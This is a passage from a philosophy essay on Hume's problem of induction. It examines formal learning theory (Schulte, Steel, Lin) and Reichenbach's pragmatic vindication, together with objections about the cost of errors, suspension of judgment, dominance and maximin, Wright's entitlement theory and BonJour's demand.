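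If the 150th emerald is green, Ben has to change his mind. He could predict a later change in color, but at some point he has to conclude that all emeralds are green, because otherwise he would never find the truth if they are. If he does this at the 150th emerald and a blue one then turns up, he has to change his mind again.

| What happens | Ana's changes of mind | Ben's changes of mind |
|---|---|---|
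| All emeralds are green | 0 | 1 |
| Emeralds are blue from the 150th on | 1 | 0 |
| Emeralds are blue from the 200th on | 1 | 2 |

Ana never has to change her mind more than once, while Ben may have to do so twice. A third person could avoid changes by waiting to draw a conclusion, but Schulte's requirement of speed excludes this, because under it people must always hold some hypothesis that they would keep if it were true. Both Ana and Ben meet this requirement, so only the number of changes separates them. Schulte reports a proof, found with Kevin Kelly, that Ana's method is the only one that is certain to find the truth, is as fast as possible in this sense, and has the smallest possible maximum number of changes.

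The same reasoning applies to a physicist who wonders whether a certain particle exists, provided that experiments would eventually detect it if it does. A physicist who assumes that the particle does not exist until an experiment detects it will change their mind at most once. One who starts by believing that it exists may have to give up that belief after many failed experiments and then return to it when a better experiment succeeds.

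Unlike convergence, Schulte's criterion favours Ana's conclusion after 100 emeralds, and even after one, but this depends on which hypotheses the scientists consider possible. Suppose they assume instead that emeralds either follow Ben's pattern, green up to the 149th and blue from the 150th on, or depart from it for good at some date. The proof still works with the colours exchanged after the 149th emerald, and the criterion then favours Ben's conclusion. If emeralds might change colour any number of times, there may be no maximum number of changes of mind to minimise, in which case the criterion favours neither conclusion. Schulte's argument therefore helps people who have already decided which colour changes to take seriously, but it is harder to see how it could help them decide.

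Philosophers still use this standard. In *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge* (2026), people differ in how many times they are willing to change their minds about a question. A person has an inductive reason to believe something if they can eventually settle the question within that limit, using a method that requires no more changes of mind than necessary.

### Steel and Howson on whether this answers Hume

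Steel (2010), in *What If the Principle of Induction Is Normative?*, claimed that formal learning theory gives a successful answer to Hume. In Steel's view, Hume's dilemma leaves out the possibility that the principle of induction is a norm, which we can justify by proving that following it serves the aim of reaching the truth. Reichenbach had used the same strategy for frequencies, and Steel applied it to general claims such as "all loaves nourish".

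Steel's principle resembles Huber's rule of accepting that all loaves nourish until a bad one turns up, but it lets people wait for some number n of good loaves first. Steel proved that people who have to choose between "all loaves nourish" and its negation are certain to settle on the truth if and only if they follow the principle. Someone who never accepts the claim, however many good loaves they eat, will fail if it is true, and someone who keeps it after eating a bad loaf will fail because it is false.

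Steel's principle does not set the number n, as Kaiser (2018) notes in *Sur le problème de l'induction*. It also does not tell people what to do before they reach n. A person could set n at a billion and maintain until then that some loaf will be bad. They would be following the principle all their life, so the short-run objection applies in full to the principle.

In *No answer to Hume*, Colin Howson (2011) called Steel's argument fallacious and denied that formal learning theory could ever answer Hume. Kaiser reports that Howson's criticism starts from Goodman's puzzle. People who consider whether all emeralds are grue, but never whether they are all green, can follow the principle and still not find the truth. Howson also denied that anyone can ensure that the true hypothesis is among those they consider.

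Steel replied that the proof was only about the choice between a general claim and its negation, and that Howson had changed the problem by changing the hypotheses. Steel also thought that Howson had confused Hume's problem with a different one, the possibility that the truth is something nobody has thought of. Kaiser thinks this reply avoids the criticism more than it answers it, and proposes always choosing between a claim and its exact negation, because then one of the two must be true.

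Kaiser is right that this guarantees a true hypothesis, but the negation may give very little information. If people learn that some emerald is not green, they still do not know what colour the next one will be. They could consider "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" separately, each against its negation, and choose a different n for each. With 100 for "grue" and 10,000 for "green", they would accept after 100 green emeralds that all emeralds are grue, and expect blue ones after the date in the definition. Steel's principle permits this. Howson's criticism shows that someone can follow the principle and make absurd predictions for as long as they live, though it does not refute the proof.

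### Ravens that nobody will ever see

Steel's proof also assumes that if a counterexample exists, somebody will find it. Lin (2022), in *Modes of Convergence to the Truth*, asks what happens without this assumption. In what Lin calls the easy raven problem, people want to know whether all ravens are black, and assume that they will eventually see a nonblack raven if one exists. In the hard raven problem, a white raven may stay hidden forever.

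Even in the easy problem, no fixed sample size is enough, just as no single date works for the straight rule in every case. In the hard problem, no method is certain to find the truth. People would make the same observations in a world where all ravens are black and in one where the only white raven is always out of sight, so whoever is right in one world is wrong in the other. Lin concludes that people should aim for the best they can achieve, which is a method that finds the truth in almost all possible cases, with exceptions that are negligible in a precise mathematical sense. No other method should succeed in all the same cases and more. The method should also never abandon the truth once it has reached it, which Lin calls stable convergence.

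Stability has consequences for the short run. Suppose someone has seen 100 ravens, all of them black, and concludes that not all ravens are black. If they will later see a white raven, their conclusion is already true, so they must not give it up. They can never rule out seeing a white raven later, so they have to keep their conclusion however many black ravens they see. But then they will never find the truth if all ravens are in fact black. Anyone who wants to meet Lin's conditions must therefore not conclude that there are non-black ravens before seeing one.

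Lin proves that only people who infer from black ravens that all ravens are black can meet all the conditions, not those who infer the opposite or never draw a conclusion. This improves on Steel's principle, which allowed people to believe the opposite for as long as they liked. But it does not determine how many ravens are enough. Someone who draws no conclusion from the first million observations, and then accepts that all ravens are black if every raven so far was black, meets the conditions as well as someone who accepts it after ten. Similarly, someone who has eaten 1,000 nourishing loaves may not conclude that there is a bad loaf, but they may still decline to conclude that all loaves are nourishing.

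## Is a reason to use induction a reason to believe its conclusions?

Reichenbach's comparison of methods leaves out the option of drawing no conclusion, as when someone who has eaten 1,000 good loaves concludes nothing about the next one. He answered people who would rather not predict at all with the example of a fisherman in unexplored water, who should cast his net because trying without knowing whether there are fish is better than being certain of catching nothing.

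### When trying has a cost

Henderson reports Marc Lange's objection that this advice "presumes that there is no cost to trying". If the sea floor is rocky and the man has only one net, which he needs tomorrow in a bay where he usually catches something, he may do better to stay ashore. Whether he should cast the net depends on how much the net is worth to him and how likely he is to find fish. Similarly, Henderson argues, whether people should follow the straight rule or make no predictions may depend on the penalty for being wrong.

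A table shows how much depends on this penalty. Suppose a right posit is worth 1 and making no posit is worth 0. Suppose also that the straight rule is always right in a world with limits and every posit is wrong in a world without them.

| | World with limits | World without limits, if errors are free | World without limits, if an error costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight rule | 1 | 0 | −4 |
| Another rule | 1 at best | 0 | −4 |
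| No prediction | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If errors carry no penalty, the straight rule is never worse than the alternatives. If each error carries a penalty of 4, the straight rule is still never worse than another rule, but in a world without limits, making no prediction is best.

Let p be the chance that the world has limits. If a success has a value of 1 and an error has a value of −4, the straight rule has an expected value of p − 4(1 − p), which is positive only if p is greater than 0.8. If an error has a value of −c, p has to be greater than c/(1 + c), which is 0.5 when c is 1 and 0.99 when c is 99.

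In practice p would have to be higher still, because the straight rule also makes mistakes in a world with limits, especially early on. If one posit in ten is wrong there, the rule gains only 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 per posit on average, and p has to be greater than about 0.89. If one in four is wrong, the rule loses 0.25 per posit, so people would do better to make no predictions even if they were certain that there were limits.

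Reichenbach's argument does not provide a value for p. In *The Theory of Probability* he asked "why not take our chance?", and explained that he meant only that success is possible, not that it has a certain probability. His view of probability also made it hard for him to say more, because it defines the chance that the world is orderly as the frequency of orderly worlds in a series of worlds, and we have only ever observed one. His conclusion that people should give up only if they knew they would fail is correct if errors carry no penalty. If an error carries a penalty of 4, someone who thought an orderly world was as likely as not would already have a good reason to give up.

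### Suspending judgment

The same difficulty arises for people who care only about knowledge. Briesen points out that if our aim were only to have as many true beliefs as possible, we should believe every statement, since we would then miss no truths. Our aim must therefore include avoiding false beliefs, and one way to avoid them is to suspend judgment. If no method of prediction works, people who suspend judgment at least add no false beliefs. Suspending judgment is then better than induction in a disordered world, so induction is no longer optimal.

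Briesen thinks the only way to answer this objection is to say that people have to make predictions to survive. Wright (2004), in *Warrant for Nothing*, describes a case where this is plainly true. Robinson Crusoe is starving on his island and can find nothing to eat except strange, brightly coloured fruit. He has no reason to think it is safe. If it is nutritious, he will live only by eating it, and if it is not, he will die either way. Reichenbach's blind man, who feels his way along a mountain path with a stick, is in a similar position. The path may lead him over a precipice, but he has no other way out of the wilderness.

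In cases like these, making no prediction also leads to a loss. If the loss is 4 for an error and 2 for making no prediction, the straight rule is the better choice when p is greater than 0.4. If both losses are 4, it is the better choice whenever there is any chance that the world has limits. Reichenbach's argument is therefore strongest where making no prediction is as bad as being wrong.

Many predictions are optional. Nobody has to bet on a horse, and Reichenbach himself advised physicists with a single set of measurements not to extend their curves far beyond it. Briesen also concedes that the need to survive is not a purely epistemic reason, meaning one that concerns only truth and error.

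This concession weakens the claim to have answered Hume. Hume was already satisfied with induction as an agent, so an argument that we should make predictions because we need to act relies on something he had granted.

Reichenbach does add a reason to choose one method over another. Hume explained induction by custom, but custom could equally lead someone to trust tarot cards. Wright thinks that if Reichenbach's reasoning succeeds, science has an authority that tarot cannot match.

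### Dominance and maximin

Shaffer (2017), in *Grounding Reichenbach's Pragmatic Vindication of Induction*, tries to make the practical side of the argument precise using two principles of decision theory, the study of how to choose when we do not know what will happen. Neither principle requires probabilities, so both suit what Reichenbach called primitive knowledge, the stage before anyone has made any inductions.

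The dominance principle recommends an act that is at least as good as the alternative whatever the world is like, and better in at least one case. Maximin recommends the act whose worst outcome is least bad. Shaffer divides possible worlds by whether they are uniform enough for an inductive method to do better than chance.

| | World uniform enough | World not uniform enough |
|---|---|---|
| Use induction | Assured success in the long run | No success |
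| Do not use induction | Possible success | No success |

Induction dominates because it assures success in one column, where the alternative makes success only possible, and both acts have the same outcome in the other column. Maximin gives a tie, since the worst outcome of both acts is no success. Shaffer breaks the tie by comparing the next worst outcomes, which again favors induction.

The result depends on treating everyone who does not use induction alike. Someone who consults a clairvoyant and someone who makes no predictions both belong in the bottom row, but only the first can lose by predicting wrongly. If people who make no predictions have a separate row and a wrong prediction is worth −4, their worst outcome is 0 and the worst outcome for people who use induction is −4. Maximin then recommends making no predictions, as expected of a principle for people who want above all to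 avoid the worst. It favours induction in Shaffer's table only because the worst outcome there is the same for everyone.

The right-hand column also depends on the assumption that no other method succeeds where induction fails, which Hertz disputed. If a clairvoyant could succeed in such a world, the bottom right entry would be "possible success" and induction would no longer dominate. In the left-hand column, "assured success" is equally true of Laplace's rule and the other convergent rules. Shaffer accepts that one could make the same argument for any inductive rule, and concludes that at this stage every one of them needs a practical justification. The table therefore supports using some convergent rule if we assume, as Reichenbach also had to, that errors do no harm and that no other kind of method can succeed in a disordered world.

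### Using a method without trusting it

Even where the dominance argument works, it may justify only an action. Wright discusses an example from Stephen Schiffer, in which an insurance company offers free cover to an airline passenger. Taking the policy dominates refusing it, because it costs nothing and will help the passenger's heirs if the plane crashes. But the passenger does not believe that the plane will crash, and would not board it if they did.

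Crusoe comes closer to believing that the fruit is edible, since he acts in every relevant way as if it were. Wright says that Crusoe accepts this without believing it, and suggests that people who follow Reichenbach similarly accept that nature is uniform. But Wright notes that they could act on Reichenbach's reasoning and still be as pessimistic about induction as they liked.

Wright (2014), in *On Epistemic Entitlement (II)*, illustrates the problem with a tape measure. Suppose someone needs to measure a table but doubts whether their only tape measure is accurate. They have a good reason to use it, because it will give the right length if it is accurate and they have no other way to find the length. But if the tape reads 180 centimetres, they cannot be confident that the table is 180 centimetres long while remaining undecided about whether the tape is accurate. They can only take the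 figure as a working assumption.

Wright once thought this made Reichenbach's approach unsuitable for defending our beliefs, but he later proposed repairing it by making trust in induction one of the options. If nature is uniform, people who trust induction will form many true and useful beliefs. People who do not trust it will form few, or will form many while incoherently distrusting the method they used. If nature is haphazard, both groups will form few. Trusting induction therefore dominates.

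One objection is that we cannot trust something just by deciding to. Wright answers that we already trust induction, and the question is whether this trust is rational. We can judge it by the same standards as the trust of an imaginary person who could choose whether to trust it.

That seems right, but the repaired table still counts only true beliefs. Moretti's *Problems for Wright's entitlement theory* develops Nikolaj Pedersen's objection that people who trust induction in a haphazard world will also form many false beliefs. People who do not trust induction will avoid those false beliefs, so trusting it is not the dominant option.

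Pedersen suggests in answer that we have aims besides truth and the avoidance of error. We also want our beliefs to be coherent, and we want to be able to see them, without contradicting ourselves, as the results of a search for truth. People who trust a method can achieve these two aims even if the method fails. Pedersen discusses trust in the senses, but if we apply the argument to induction and give one point for each aim achieved, the scores are as follows.

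| | Four aims, uniform world | Four aims, haphazard world | Two aims, uniform world | Two aims, haphazard world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust induction and form beliefs | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Do not trust it and form few beliefs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If we count all four aims, trust is better in both worlds. Moretti replies that many philosophers value coherence only because it helps us reach the truth. They would count only truth and the avoidance of error, and trust would then be better in one world and worse in the other. Trust and distrust would have the same total across the two worlds, but comparing totals is reasonable only if both worlds are equally likely, and Reichenbach's argument gives no reason to think they are.

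Another problem with the extra aims is that an astrologer with coherent beliefs and complete trust in astrology would score 2 even if every horoscope were false, while someone who suspended judgment would score 1. A defence of induction should not make it better to trust astrology than to have no opinion, so Wright's repair does not succeed in this form.

### BonJour's demand

BonJour thinks a justification of induction has to give a reason to believe its conclusions. Shaffer quotes BonJour's 1986 complaint that Reichenbach offers no reason to think inductive conclusions are "to any degree likely to be true". BonJour adds that Reichenbach's argument is compatible with the deepest scepticism and so hardly counts as a solution.

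Reichenbach never claimed to provide such a reason. In the letter telling Russell that blind posits need no belief, he also wrote that we can call an inductive conclusion probable only after we have made many other inductions. People who have kept records of many foods can therefore say that the next loaf will probably nourish them. But their statement is about frequencies and depends on a further blind posit, so it would not satisfy BonJour.

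Part of this dispute is about the word "justified". BonJour calls a belief justified if there is a reason to think it likely to be true, while Reichenbach calls a procedure justified if it is the best available way to reach an aim. Both could agree that the convergence proof gives no reason to think that a posit of 0.33 after 100 events is close to the limit, but that it gives some reason to keep correcting the posit.

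They would still disagree about whether anyone can meet BonJour's demand. BonJour tries to meet it in *In Defense of Pure Reason* (1998). According to *Bonjour's A Priori Justification of Induction*, he holds that we can know by reason alone that the conclusion of a standard inductive argument is likely if its premise is true. The premise must state what proportion of observed A's were B's and that the circumstances varied suitably. Someone who has eaten good loaves from many bakeries, in many seasons, would have such a premise.

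Henderson counts BonJour among the philosophers who rely on inference to the best explanation. A long run of nourishing loaves needs an explanation, and a law that connects bread with nourishment would provide one. Reichenbach would object that calling this law likely has to be a claim about a frequency, which we cannot know by reason alone. Another problem does not depend on his view of probability. A law that held only until today would explain the same loaves, so BonJour needs a reason to think that the permanent law is more likely to be true, not just neater.

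The disagreement also affects what people should do. Someone with the kind of reason BonJour wants might know that a prediction has a 95 percent chance of being right, and so have good grounds to make it when an error means a loss of 4. Someone with only Reichenbach's kind of reason would not have those grounds. Pincock also treats Reichenbach's disagreement with Russell as substantive.

BonJour's objection is decisive only against someone who claims that the convergence argument gives a reason to believe inductive conclusions.

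### Other last resorts

People sometimes have good reasons to act on things they do not believe. *Going For Broke* (Cohen 2010) compares Reichenbach's argument with several last-resort strategies. In one, a bridge player can win only if the opponent on her right holds a certain king. The bidding suggests that the king is on her left, but in that case she will lose whatever she does, so she plays as if it were on her right.

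Such arguments are strong when nothing else could work and failing is no worse than what would happen anyway. Replacing the goalkeeper with an extra attacker makes an ice hockey team more likely to score but even more likely to concede. This is a bad idea in the middle of a game, but it can be the best option for a team that is one goal behind in the last minute, because losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one. But in tournament bridge, missing the target by two tricks is worse than missing it by one, so the player may be wise to give up her only chance of winning.

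Cohen thinks Reichenbach's argument differs from the bridge player's in that Reichenbach did not claim that induction is the only method that could work, or even the best. He could tell a doubter only that if induction fails, nothing else will succeed. Cohen also sees no urgency, since philosophers have lived with Hume's problem for centuries. Philosophers can wait for a solution, but a hungry person has to decide today whether to eat a loaf of bread.

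Cohen suggests that Reichenbach has an advantage too, because induction has no counterpart to losing by two goals instead of one. This overlooks Lange's point that a person who acts on a wrong prediction may lose a net, a harvest or a life that they would have kept by not acting on it.

Another of Cohen's cases bears on belief. An alcoholic joins a programme that requires her to surrender to a higher power. She cannot do this while seriously doubting that there is one, whereas the bridge player can play for the king on her right while believing that it is on her left. Cohen finds it hard to say where Reichenbach falls between these cases, because Reichenbach tied belief so closely to action that his followers could not honestly say they were only acting as if induction worked. But Reichenbach's letter to Russell puts him nearer to the bridge player. A person who follows the straight rule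 for Reichenbach's reasons can eat the next loaf without believing that it will nourish them.
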